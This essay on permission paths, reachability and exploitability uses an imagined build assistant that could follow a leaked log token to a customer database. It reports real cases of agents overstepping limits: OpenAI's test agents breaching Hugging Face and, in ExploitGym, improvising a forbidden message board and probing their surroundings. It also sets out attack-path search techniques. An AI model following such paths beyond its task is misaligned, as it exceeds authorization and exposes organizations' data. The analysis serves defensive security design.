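# Latent permission paths and the AI agents that search for them

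## Permission paths, reachability and exploitability

Access control is the part of computer security that governs which people and programs may use which resources, such as files, databases, servers and logs. People and programs act through accounts. Each account has permissions, which are the actions that a system's rules directly allow it to take, such as reading one folder or restarting one server. To act as an account, a person or program presents a credential, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a token (a string of characters that stands in for a login). Many tokens are "bearer tokens", which any person or program that has one can use. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) is the internet standard for these tokens.

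An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a cloud account, to act over many steps. Like any other program, it needs credentials. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes two ways of supplying them: a user delegates authority to the agent to act on the user's behalf, or the organization gives the agent its own identity.

Access to one thing often leads to access to another. A log may contain a password, and the password may open a server that holds more passwords. Large systems contain many such chains from minor accounts to important data, and organizations left many of them in place because few attackers seemed likely to find and complete them. Agents can keep searching with little effort, sometimes from inside the systems that contain the chains. People therefore now disagree about how tightly to limit an agent's credential, and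 the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a concrete case in that dispute.

### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A permission covers only a program's next action, while authority covers everything the program can bring about, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob doesn't, but Bob is permitted to exchange messages with Alice. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. That authority depends on how Alice behaves as well as on who is permitted to access or communicate with what.

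"Permission" and "authority" are nearly synonyms in ordinary English, and programmers mix them up too. In Nicol's thread *Permity* (2026) on a security mailing list, one programmer proposed merging the terms, and Alan Karp replied with the example of a web server. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, but any visitor who requests the page sees what is in the file, because the server reads it and sends the contents out. Someone who looked only at permissions could wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets. Karp added that an account's authority can change while its permissions stay the same, if the program at the other end starts behaving differently.

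ESXi is VMware's software for running many virtual machines on one physical computer. In July 2024 Microsoft disclosed that ESXi machines connected to a company's directory of accounts gave full administrative rights to any group named "ESX Admins", whether or not anyone had created such a group on purpose. An account with the seemingly minor permission to create a group therefore had authority over the machines. *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025), by SpecterOps, a security company that maps such relationships, describes real networks in which paths led to "ESX Admins" from a group as broad as "Authenticated Users".

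The distinction matters for the principle of least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 rule that a program should hold only the access its job requires. Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether the rule means least permission or least authority, and saw an enormous difference between the two. The difference is hard to ignore with agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent may read an output, write to another system, trigger a workflow or hand a task to a second agent. Each permission can look harmless while the combination creates a risk that reviewing permissions one at a time misses. An agent with no access to sensitive data may even be able to approve someone else's access to it.

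### The build assistant

An imaginary company has 200 resources, including code repositories, logs, servers and databases. It runs an AI build assistant, an agent that works out why builds fail. A build is the process that turns source code into a working program. The assistant's credential lets it read three of the resources: the source code, the test results and the build log.

```
build assistant
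  |-- may read --> source code
  |-- may read --> test results
  |-- may read --> build log
                     |
                     | contains
                     v
                   deployment token
                     |
                     | can start jobs on
                     v
                   build server
                     |
                     | stores credential of
                     v
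                   backup account
                     |
                     | can read
                     v
                   customer database
```

The route from the assistant to the customer database has five steps:

1. The assistant opens the build log, as its job requires.
2. In the log it finds a deployment token, which a script printed there while publishing an earlier release.
3. It presents the token to the build server and starts a job. The token is valid, so the server runs the job.
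4. The job reads the backup account's password, which the server keeps for its nightly copies.
5. The assistant signs in as the backup account and reads the customer database. A backup account has to be able to read whatever it copies.

This is a permission path, a sequence of steps in which each gives the access needed for the next. The assistant breaks no rule that any machine along the way enforces, and no step needs a software flaw. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the general pattern "semantic privilege escalation". Privilege escalation ordinarily means gaining access beyond what an account's owner intended. In the semantic kind, an agent makes a series of tool calls that the system authorizes individually, but their combined effect exceeds the intended scope. A control that checks one call at a time would allow all of them.

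The token in the log is a realistic step. *Secrets detected in pipeline's console output*, a page of Palo Alto Networks' product documentation, describes a rule for detecting secrets exposed this way and warns that an intruder can use them for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine or account to others.

Security engineers call a drawing like the one above an attack graph, which SpecterOps' *(Why) IAM demands an #AttackGraph First Approach* (2025) defines as a map of control relationships, "direct and transitive". An ordinary access review of the build assistant would list only three arrows. The attack graph also includes the arrows that lead on from those three. This makes repairs easy to see, because removing any one arrow on the route cuts the assistant off from the database. Either revoking the token or moving the backup password off the build server would work.

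### Three terms for what lies on the graph

A latent path is a permission path that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has used. "Latent" refers only to the path's history. Every arrow in the company's graph would work today for whoever tried it. SpecterOps reports finding networks in which every ordinary user had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because the users never exercised those rights.

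Latent paths can also be very numerous. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) built an attack graph of one organization with some 198,000 machines and 92,000 accounts, using eight and a half days of records from March 2007. They modeled an intruder who takes over one machine, uses the identities of the people logged in to it to take over every machine those people administer, and repeats the process. From 981 of 1,000 randomly sampled machines, the intruder could reach more than 1,000 others. The researchers assumed that people keep logging in to the same machines. Without that assumption, in a separate sample of 100 starting points, the median intruder still reached over 700 machines within a day. Yet Dunagan and colleagues knew of no such attack on the internal network of any large enterprise. The figures are old, but they show that attack paths can be widespread even when no one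 is known to have used them.

The reachable set of a credential is all the resources that some permission path connects to it. For the build assistant, this is only five of the 200 resources, but they include the build server and the customer database as well as the three it may read.

A set computed this way is a worst case. Miller and Shapiro describe a bound on authority that uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes nothing about how programs will behave, in effect treating them all as hostile. Resources outside the bound are reliably unreachable, while those inside it might be reachable. The company's other 195 resources are therefore ruled out, provided the graph has no missing arrows. An arrow would be missing if, for example, the graph's makers forgot that logs can contain tokens. The customer database might be reachable, but knowing more about program behavior can tighten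 the bound, and the database would drop out of the set if the company could rely on the build server to keep jobs away from stored passwords. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these bounds, though computing them for a real company is a separate problem.

Practical exploitability is how likely a real actor is to find and complete a path, given the resources it requires, its difficulty and the risk of detection. The nearest official term is probably *likelihood of occurrence*. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, this term means a weighted score that rests on somebody's judgment of how probable it is that a particular threat could exploit a particular weakness. An older, related concept is the work factor, which compares the effort needed to defeat a protection with the resources of the likely attacker.

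Exploitability belongs to a path and an actor together. If p₁ is the chance that some actor manages the first step, p₂ the chance of the second given the first, and so on, then the chance of completing the build assistant's path in one attempt is

p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

In a made-up example, an actor who succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes the path in about 8% of attempts, while one who succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes it in about 59%. The graph and the reachable set are the same for both actors. Repairs also affect the two measures differently. Hiding the token among a million lines of log output may lower exploitability but doesn't change the reachable set. Revoking the token shrinks the set and reduces this path's exploitability to zero.

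### Why paths accumulate

Hardly anyone designs a path like the build assistant's. In the invented company, developers look after the log, a release team issued the token, an infrastructure team runs the server and database administrators set up the backup account. Each team could defend its decision. Dunagan and colleagues blamed such paths on the "aggregation of locally reasonable decisions", which large organizations had no tools to see as a whole. Responsibility for identities is still divided among teams. SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity Attack Path Management 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 541 security decision-makers at organizations with at least 10,000 employees. Half said a dedicated identity team was responsible for managing identities, 41% named IT operations, 41% named cloud or development operations, and 28% named an outside provider; some named more than one.

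Access also tends to outlive its reason. People change jobs and keep their old privileges, or an administrator opens a machine to a large group for a presentation and forgets to close it again; Dunagan and colleagues found both. Part of the cause is labor. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), enterprises settled for giving access by role because no one could reset a person's permissions for every task. The identity company Veza counted 824,000 accounts, 8% of all those in its data, that had no human owner in personnel records and still held live access. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), an analysis of 2.4 million workers, found that in most enterprise applications only 4 in 100 workers took any action over 90 days, and that those few used 17% of the permissions available to them. (The title's 96% is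 the share of workers who did nothing, which is a different quantity from the share of permissions nobody used.)

Credentials are also left in files, including on build servers. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found at least one secret, meaning a password, key or token, in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. About 28% of leaks arose entirely outside code repositories, in places such as collaboration tools. Of the secrets that GitGuardian found valid in public repositories in 2022, 64% still worked four years later, which it attributes to teams' fear that replacing a credential will break a running system. In one large supply-chain attack that GitGuardian analyzed, 59% of the compromised machines were automated build machines rather than personal workstations, and 44% of all the compromised machines held more than ten secrets.

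The companies that produced these numbers sell products to fix the problem they measure, so the numbers are better evidence that the pattern is common than of its exact rate. Still, the numbers are consistent with what Dunagan and other Microsoft researchers saw in 2007, before most of these products existed.

### Attackers' agents and an organization's own

Two different agents could follow the path to the customer database. An outside attacker uses the first to break in and move around. It starts with no access, has to gain a foothold (a first compromised machine or account), and searches because its operator wants the data. SpecterOps' *Mythos, Machine-Speed Exploitation, and the Growing Importance of Identity Attack Paths* (2026), written by the company's chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, considers this case. Atkinson distinguishes vulnerabilities,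 which determine where an attacker can get in, from attack paths, which determine what the attacker can reach from there. He argues that AI can make a network more dangerous without creating new paths, because it supplies more starting points and shortens the time from foothold to goal.

The build assistant is the other sort. The organization put it inside, gave it a valid credential and told it to read the log, so nobody has to break in. Suppose a build fails because a test needs a customer record that the assistant cannot open. An agent trying to finish the job might try the token it has just seen, even with no attacker involved. Whether agents actually do this is an empirical question, and some security research excludes it from the start. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that agents do not escalate privileges "unless prompted by external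 adversarial input". That assumption still allows for prompt injection, a mixed case in which an outsider plants instructions in text that the organization's agent will read, so that the agent carries out the attacker's intent with the organization's credential.

An organization's own agents can be hard to tell apart from its staff. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which was funded by a vendor of access controls. In the survey, 43% of organizations ran agents on shared service accounts and 31% let them operate under a human user's identity, while 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than necessary.

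The company can't choose where an intruder's agent will start, so any credential could be the first step. It does choose where the build assistant starts, so it has to decide what credential to give it. The credential is modest if judged by its permissions, which cover only three resources, all needed for the job. But it leads to the customer database, so a limit based on reachability would require the company to cut the path or withhold the log. A limit based on practical exploitability would allow the credential if the assistant, or anyone who takes over the credential, were unlikely enough to complete all five steps. Which of these measures should set the limit on an agent's credential?

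## The case for limiting credentials by everything they can reach

People who want to limit a credential by its reachable set believe that the difficulty of finding a path used to protect whatever lay at the end of it, and that AI agents have removed this protection. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Organizations could live with long permission paths because finding the right sequence of steps cost an attacker a great deal.
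2. AI agents make that search cheap.
3. A path's length or obscurity therefore no longer protects it.
4. An organization should therefore judge a credential by its reachable set, and cut paths or withhold the credential until the set contains nothing that the holder shouldn't have.

Under this rule, the company can't justify its build assistant's credential by arguing that the deployment token is hard to find in the log.

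### The cost of finding the sequence

Several companies make parts of this argument, though not all of them go as far as premise 4. The fullest version is in *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion by Delinea, which sells access-management products. Delinea argues that each step of the intrusion used a familiar kind of weakness, and that someone had presumably looked at several of these weaknesses and accepted the risk. On this account, it was harder to work out which few moves, out of thousands, join into a path across systems that belong to different teams than to find any single flaw. The intruding agents, which OpenAI was testing at the time, took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days to find one such path, and most of them failed.

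Security teams usually rate their findings one at a time. In the invented company, one reviewer might rate the token in the build log as minor, since only staff can read the log and the token only starts jobs. Another might rate the backup password on the build server as minor, since only approved jobs run there. Both ratings are reasonable, but together the two findings give access to the customer database. Delinea thinks that rating findings this way relies on nobody having the patience to combine the minor ones. It would ask what a finding combines with instead of whether it is exploitable on its own.

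Defenders can't list the combinations faster than an agent can try them, so Delinea recommends controls that take no more effort to run against ten thousand attempts than against ten, such as narrow permissions and credentials that expire automatically. Delinea sells products for both, but its reasoning doesn't depend on them. One of its rules, useful to anyone, is that a flaw that lets an intruder read a program's files exposes at least every credential the program keeps there. A company can count those credentials in advance, without having to guess the intruder's skill.

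OpenAI draws a similar lesson in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It warns organizations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by the attention of individual human attackers. Agents can persist from one task to the next, share discoveries, and combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attack paths that a team might miss when assessing each weakness separately. OpenAI recommends least privilege, separated networks and several independent controls, on the assumption that any one of them may fail, but it doesn't propose a limit based on reachable sets.

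Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps also does not go as far as premise 4. Atkinson concludes that defenders should treat any reachable path to something valuable as more likely to be used than before, and should fix the paths with the worst consequences first. This approach still relies on an estimate of likelihood, so it is compatible with a limit based on practical exploitability.

Some direct evidence for premise 2 comes from AI developers. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that their biggest worry from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview was the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploit primitives and combine those into complete attack chains. Exploit primitives are partial abilities, such as reading a piece of memory that should be off limits. Unlike those chains, the build assistant's path contains no software flaws,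 but in both cases the hard part is putting the pieces in order.

### A model of the search

A simple model shows what determines how easily a searcher can find a path. Suppose the path has five steps and the searcher has 20 options at each, such as 20 strings in a log that might be tokens, or 20 servers that might accept one. Exactly one option at each step is right. The searcher can list all 20, every trial takes the same time, failed trials do no harm, and nobody notices and stops the search.

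A path of five steps with 20 options at each has 20⁵ = 3,200,000 possible sequences. In the worst case, the searcher learns only whether a whole sequence reached the database, and may have to try them all. If the system confirms each correct step immediately, the searcher can find the steps one at a time, which takes at most 5 × 20 = 100 trials.

| | Trials at most | 15 minutes a trial | 10 seconds a trial | 10 seconds a trial, 1,000 agents |
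|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct step confirmed | 100 | 25 hours | about 17 minutes | 50 seconds |
| No confirmation until the end | 3.2 million | about 91 years | about 370 days | about 9 hours |

The 15 minutes is an assumed time for a person who looks things up and types commands, and the ten seconds is an assumed time for an agent. For comparison, all the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion together averaged one action every 22 seconds. The last column assumes that agents share results immediately. Each step has only 20 options, so when the system confirms each step, only 20 of the 1,000 agents have anything to do, and they finish in five rounds.

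Confirmation cuts the number of trials by a factor of 32,000. Working at an agent's speed instead of a person's cuts the time by a factor of 90, and using 1,000 agents cuts the time for a blind search by a factor of 1,000. Confirmation also matters more than the length of the path. With b options at each of n steps, a blind search takes up to bⁿ trials and a confirmed search up to b × n. A sixth step would raise the blind figure to 64 million trials, or about 20 years for one agent, and the confirmed figure from 100 to 120 trials, adding about three minutes.

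A combination lock with five dials protects well against a thief who can only set all the dials and pull, but poorly if each dial clicks when it reaches the right number. Computer systems often give similar feedback at each step. A build server accepts or rejects a token, possibly with a message explaining why, and a password either signs the user in or doesn't. These responses help legitimate users correct their mistakes, but they help a searcher in the same way.

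In practice, confirmation is usually less informative than in the model, because the searcher learns that a step works but not whether it leads anywhere useful. Suppose that three of the 20 options at each step grant some new access, but only one of the three continues toward the database. The searcher may have to follow all three, then three more from each of those, and so on. The worst case is 20 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81) = 2,420 trials, which would take the person 25 days of nonstop work and the agent less than seven hours. The argument is probably strongest for paths like this, since hardly anyone would spend 25 days searching, but an agent could finish overnight.

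The fully confirmed path is a weaker example for the argument than it looks, because a determined human attacker could easily spend twenty-five hours, or about three working days, on it. If the path was safe before agents, it was because nobody had a reason to spend three days on this credential rather than on one of thousands of others. Agents also weaken that protection, because they can search many credentials quickly. Searching for one such path from each of 1,000 credentials would take a person up to 25,000 hours, or about twelve working years, but would take a single agent less than twelve days.

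When trials take little effort, an actor can also attempt the same path more times. The weaker of the two imaginary actors described earlier completed the build assistant's path in about 8% of attempts. That actor would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. But real attempts may not be independent, because an agent that misunderstands a step once is likely to misunderstand it again.

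### Why the limit should cover authority

Premise 4 is older than AI agents, and one argument for it doesn't involve search. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on how separately written programs can cooperate without harming each other, uses the example of Solitaire. The game needs very little authority, such as the ability to save a score in a file that the player picks. On a conventional system it runs with all the player's authority, so it could delete the player's files or search their email. Solitaire presumably does neither, but an attacker who took control of it through a bug could do anything the player is authorized to do. If the game had only the authority it needed, the worst a corrupted copy could do would be to fail to run or report a false score.

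Miller calls this the principle of least authority, and stresses that least authority includes enough to get the job done. How much is enough depends on how a program receives its instructions. The Unix commands cp and cat can both copy one file into another. A user gives cp two file names, and cp looks the files up itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. With cat, the user's shell (the program that interprets typed commands) opens the two files and passes them to cat, which needs access to nothing else. An agent asked to investigate last night's failed build is like cp if it gets a credential for the company's whole log store, and like cat if it gets only the relevant log.

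Miller also shows why checking permissions can't enforce a limit on authority. In the earlier example, Bob could reach the password file through Alice. Even a perfect forecast of every permission Bob will ever receive would miss this, because he may never need permission for the file himself. The check therefore approves some policies it should reject. A reachability check instead rejects many policies that are fine, so Miller preferred a tighter limit that takes some programs' behavior into account.

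A permission check can go wrong even when nobody misbehaves. Miller discusses a 1984 proposal by Karger and Herbert to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to access a given program, here called Carol. Alice, following good practice, might give Bob access to Carol only through a small intermediary program that she can switch off later. Bob can then use Carol without being on the officer's list.

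In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) criticized the usual way of describing access, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. The table records who may do what at one moment but leaves out how its entries can change. They defended an alternative, the object-capability system, in which a program can act on something only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it, and can pass that reference only to programs it can already access. In such a system, two groups of programs with no connection between them can't become connected. The reachability argument depends on this property, because an agent with 3.2 million sequences to try will eventually find one that works unless the company has cut the path.

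Ordinary credentials make such cuts harder. In 1984 Boebert argued that capability systems can't keep sensitive information from leaking to users without clearance. Miller and colleagues replied that this is true only where the system can't tell a capability from ordinary data, so that a program can pass on access wherever it can write text. The build assistant's deployment token is this sort of text, and everyone who reads the log has it. To limit a credential by its reachable set, the company therefore has to track where secrets might have ended up, as well as who has permission to do what.

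Miller's argument would apply even to a path that took a century to find, so it doesn't need premises 1 to 3. Those premises are for people who accepted the principle of least authority in theory but thought the risk was too small to justify following it.

### Cost, feedback and conduct

The version that starts from the effort of searching is easier to dispute. Under Premise 1, latent paths survived because of that effort, but Dunagan and colleagues attributed their survival to organizations having no way to see the paths as a whole. Delinea also concedes that the decisive steps in the Hugging Face intrusion didn't require an agent's speed and that a human could have taken them. Agents may still make it worthwhile to look for many more such paths, but this one successful intrusion is weak evidence that search used to be the obstacle. Besides taking time, a search also risks detection, and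 the model above sets that risk to zero.

Premise 3 depends on feedback, and some steps give very little. If a server locks an account after three wrong passwords, an agent can't try 20. If a step's result appears only after the nightly backup, trying 20 options one at a time takes 20 nights. The agent also has to think of the right option. So difficulty can still protect some paths, and premise 3 is too strong as a general statement. Its defenders could reply that a company rarely knows which of its steps give useful feedback, and so shouldn't rely on a lack of it. That reply seems right for paths that nobody has examined, but weaker for a path where the company has deliberately added a lockout.

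Premise 2 establishes only that the company's own build assistant could search with little effort, and the company also needs to know whether it would. OpenAI's findings are mixed. While taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, its agents improvised a message board against the rules of the test. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, which made up only 22% of the test's 898 tasks. Agents were also more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they were allowed to work. But in preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that come with Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its original level.

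A well-instructed build assistant with a solvable task might therefore never try the token. If the company leaves the path open for this reason, it is relying on the assistant's conduct and on nobody else obtaining the token. An intruder who stole it would give different instructions to the next agent that used it.

Premise 4 also doesn't follow directly from premise 3, because other things might protect a path even if length and obscurity no longer do. The build server could keep jobs away from stored passwords, or an engineer could notice an odd job and stop it. To reach premise 4, a defender has to add that such protections are too unreliable to count, or that the company can't estimate them well enough to depend on them. That may be reasonable when a reachability limit disrupts little, as with the build assistant, whose credential leads to only two resources beyond the three it needs.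 It is much harder to accept for a network like the one Dunagan and colleagues mapped, where 98% of the sampled machines led to more than 1,000 others. A strict limit there would reject almost every credential in use, and the company still wouldn't know which path to cut first.

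## The case for limiting credentials by practical exploitability

Almost every large organization would fail a strict reachability test. According to SpecterOps' figures in CyberWire's *From Access to Attack Paths*, every customer network had at least one ordinary account with a path to a critical resource, and on average 70% of ordinary users had a path to some high-value target. SpecterOps' *Identity APM Has Gone Mainstream. The Hard Work Is Just Starting* (2026) reports over 650 billion attack paths across the 110 million identities the company monitors, or about 5,900 per identity. Nobody can remove that many paths. Even among survey respondents who already use software to map them, 56% wanted better help deciding what to fix first.

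People who would limit a credential by practical exploitability compare the expected loss from a path with the cost of cutting it. Let p be the chance that someone completes the path within a year, L the loss if they do, and K the yearly cost of cutting the path, including any work this slows down. Cutting the path is worthwhile when p × L > K. Suppose that losing the customer database would cost the invented company $2 million, and that keeping the backup password off the build server would cost $10,000 a year. Cutting the path is then worthwhile if p exceeds 0.5%.

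A strict reachability limit leaves out p and K, and requires the cut simply because the path exists. This makes little difference when there are only a handful of paths, but if there are thousands, the company may spend the year closing paths that nobody would have used and not get to the one that somebody does use. The argument for limiting by exploitability, however, depends on how accurately the company estimates p.

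### The work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which gave computer security the principle of least privilege, also suggested a way to estimate practical exploitability. This measure, the work factor, compares the effort an attack requires with the attacker's resources. Whether a password is strong enough, for example, depends on who is guessing. The paper uses a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need up to 26 days without a break to try them all, so the password might be adequate against that person. A computer trying a million passwords a second would need less than half a second.

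Saltzer and Schroeder had doubts about the idea and left it out of their eight main design principles. They explained that it came from analysts of physical security and applies only imperfectly to computers. Designers can count the guesses needed to find a password, but many other protections can't be attacked systematically. An intruder has to wait for a hardware failure or look for a programmer's mistake, and how long that takes is very hard to estimate reliably.

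Latent paths have both problems. Once the company has drawn the build assistant's path on a graph, it can count the trials each step needs, as with the password. But for a path it hasn't found, the company has to guess how long somebody else would take to find a mistake its own staff missed.

The paper also contains a principle that the reachability camp can use, open design, under which a protection shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Yet Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that measures outside the computer, such as "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences", can supply part of what a system needs. They seem to have objected to obscurity only when a mechanism fails without it.

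### Why attackers ignore most weaknesses

In the usual model of security, an attacker studies one defender, then finds and exploits the weakest link, so the defender has to block every possible attack. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, pointed out that this model doesn't match what happens to most people. Nearly two billion people used the internet at the time, and many of them neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year.

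In Herley's explanation, a scalable attack costs the attacker almost the same however many people it reaches. *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's talk, says that sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it reaches far fewer people, and the attacker has to pick victims who are worth more than average. That works only if a few people have most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are.

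Florêncio and Herley developed the point in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), arguing that an attack must be profitable on average across all the targets the attacker tries, not just those where it works. Their example is a bank customer who uses a dog's name as a password. An attacker who knows the name may get into an occasional account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth.

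In an invented example, if each name takes $1 of effort to find, one name in 10,000 opens an account, and each account yields $2,000, then an attacker who tries a million names spends $1 million to take $200,000. The attack loses $800,000, but anyone who heard only about the hundred victims would think that dogs' names were a serious security problem. If an agent can find each name for five cents, the same million names cost $50,000 and the attack makes $150,000. The expected-loss argument still holds, because its defenders can recalculate with the new cost, but the company's old conclusion is no longer correct.

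These economics apply to mass crime against ordinary internet users. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* calls the block-everything model "entirely inappropriate" to that setting, but appropriate where the stakes require high assurance. A company's customer database is probably somewhere in between. Its value is concentrated and easy to see, so it is the sort of target a criminal would make an individual effort to attack. The economics apply even less to the build assistant, because it doesn't need a profit. If it tries the deployment token, it does so to fix a build, and the company pays for the computing.

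### From Heat-ray to BloodHound

The case for reachability depends partly on the claim that long paths went unused because people couldn't find them. Two tools for mapping Windows networks provide some evidence on this.

Heat-ray, the system behind the Microsoft measurements from 2007, was a tool for defenders. Its graph had 4.5 million arrows of four kinds: a person had logged in to a machine, an account belonged to a group, an account administered a machine, or a group administered a machine. In each round, the software looked for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces. To do this quickly, it sampled starting points and estimated how many shortest paths crossed each arrow. It then showed 900 proposed changes to an administrator, who accepted some and rejected others. Before the next round, a machine-learning model used those answers to predict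 which other changes would be acceptable.

Dunagan and colleagues ran ten rounds, judging the proposals by guidelines they had drawn up after working with the organization's administrators. They accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals in less than three hours. Of 1,000 sampled machines, 981 initially led to more than 1,000 others. One round cut that number to 453, and ten rounds cut it to 41. Simpler rules, which removed the administrative rights of the most powerful groups and restricted the most powerful accounts to one machine each, still left more than 240 such machines.

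An attacker could find paths without the full map, which relied on data-collection systems that had taken several person-years to build. Dunagan and colleagues described how an intruder could query the company directory, search a victim's email for machine names or watch the machine's network connections to find the next target. They noted that attackers had already spread across several institutions in a similar way, and warned administrators not to rely on paths being hard to discover.

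Heat-ray never became a product. In 2016 a group of penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks, released BloodHound, a tool that made the search available to attackers as well. It worked on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and machines. *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (Robbins, Vazarkar and Schroeder, 2016) describes the method it replaced. Testers gathered credentials, looked at what those credentials opened, moved to a new machine and started again. They could see the whole path only after reaching the end. In the paper's example, Bob administers Steve's computer and Steve administers Mary's, so Bob in effect administers Mary's too, perhaps without anyone intending it.

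BloodHound's collector queries the directory and the machines to find which groups each user belongs to, who administers each machine and who is logged in where. Any ordinary user can run it. The program then searches the resulting graph for the shortest path to an administrator of the whole network. According to *BloodHound* (Robbins, 2017), work that used to take two and a half weeks now took an hour. Other developers soon released tools that also carried out the steps along the path.

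Testers could find the paths before 2016, but it took them weeks. Clients paid testers for that time, whereas criminals had to expect a return on it. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) describes attackers before BloodHound as relying on experience and rules of thumb, and hoping to reach the top account by chance. The search was a real obstacle, but it is too strong to say that attackers could not find the paths.

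If the effort of searching had been the main protection, organizations should have had to close most of their paths once that effort disappeared. Ten years later, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) calls attack-graph analysis standard practice in enterprise security, yet SpecterOps, which now develops BloodHound, still counts its customers' paths in the hundreds of billions. Something other than attackers' ignorance of them presumably protects many of these paths. This evidence is weak, though, because real attackers do use these graphs, and a path that still exists may have been used.

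BloodHound also made only one kind of search easy. Its first version covered group memberships, administrator rights and logins, which Windows keeps in a form programs can query. It would have missed the build assistant's path, which starts with a token in a log. An agent that can read the log makes searching for such paths easy too, so the last ten years may be a poor guide to what follows.

### Short routes, low value and fear of detection

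A rival explanation is that attackers did not need long paths. XM Cyber, which sells software that looks for attack paths in customers' networks, gave a year of results to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyze. XM Cyber's *Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2023) reports that 52% of critical assets in company-run networks were one hop from the attacker's first foothold, 70% were within three hops, and 82% were within four. In the cloud, about 92% were one hop away. Software found these routes, and criminals did not necessarily take them, but if the figures are roughly right, an intruder would seldom have had a reason to attempt a long path.

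This is less reassuring about a company's own agents than about intruders. An intruder can choose the easiest foothold and ignore the long paths, but the build assistant always starts from its own credential, and the short route to the customer database may begin at an account it doesn't have.

XM Cyber also found that 75% of exposures (weaknesses that an attacker could use) were dead ends, with no onward route to a critical asset. The figure was 74% in the next year's edition, according to a summary on Vulners. Advocates of exploitability like this number because it lets a company with the typical 11,000 exposures set aside three quarters of them. But the finding is more about reachability than likelihood, because the company needs reachability analysis to show that the graph contains no path from an exposure to a critical asset before discarding it.

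Based on Herley's economics, the explanation would be low value, which would apply to many accounts that lead only to ordinary desktops. Search that takes little effort undermines this explanation more directly than the others, as with the dogs' names.

The third possible explanation is fear of detection. Robbins said that the slow manual process had given attackers many opportunities to reveal themselves, and that defenders relied on it. BloodHound looks for the path with the fewest hops partly because each hop is another chance to fail or be noticed. The explanations overlap, because a criminal who can reach a valuable machine in two detectable steps won't take six to reach a less valuable one, and no available figures separate them. But they have very different consequences. Easier search makes more low-value targets worthwhile, but it gives attackers no reason to avoid short routes and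 doesn't make failed logins harder to detect.

### Barriers that persistence doesn't remove

The security consultancy TrustedSec made the best recent version of the argument in August 2026. Its *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* argues that AI makes it easier for attackers to persist but doesn't give them an equivalent of noclip mode, a video-game cheat that lets a player walk through walls. An agent can try more variations, work out why one failed and continue long after a person would have given up. But a machine with no network route to another doesn't acquire one "because someone wrote a better prompt," and a server that rejects tokens from unapproved devices will keep rejecting them however many times an agent tries.

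TrustedSec's main example is an attack on WordPress, software that runs a large share of the world's websites and that people had been examining for more than twenty years. Adam Kues, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber, told four AI agents to find a way to take over a site without logging in. He insisted on a typical installation, because models will otherwise meet such a request by assuming settings that hardly anyone uses. The agents found a flaw in how WordPress handles batches of requests and used it to read the database. They then spent several more hours turning this into administrator access and the ability to run code.

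The consultancy suggests asking whether an attacker can reach a weakness, whether it exists in a common configuration, whether its preconditions are realistic, and whether using it gives the attacker anything useful. The answer to all four questions is yes for both the WordPress flaw and the build assistant's path. The assistant reads the log every day, the token works, the server routinely keeps the backup password, and the path ends at the customer database. A competent exploitability review would flag this path, as a reachability check does.

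The two measures would also agree if the company made the build server accept the token only from the release team's machines. This enforced barrier would remove an arrow from the graph and so shrink the assistant's reachable set. TrustedSec's walls are therefore an objection to carelessly drawn graphs, which include arrows for steps the system would refuse, and less of an objection to reachability itself than they first appear.

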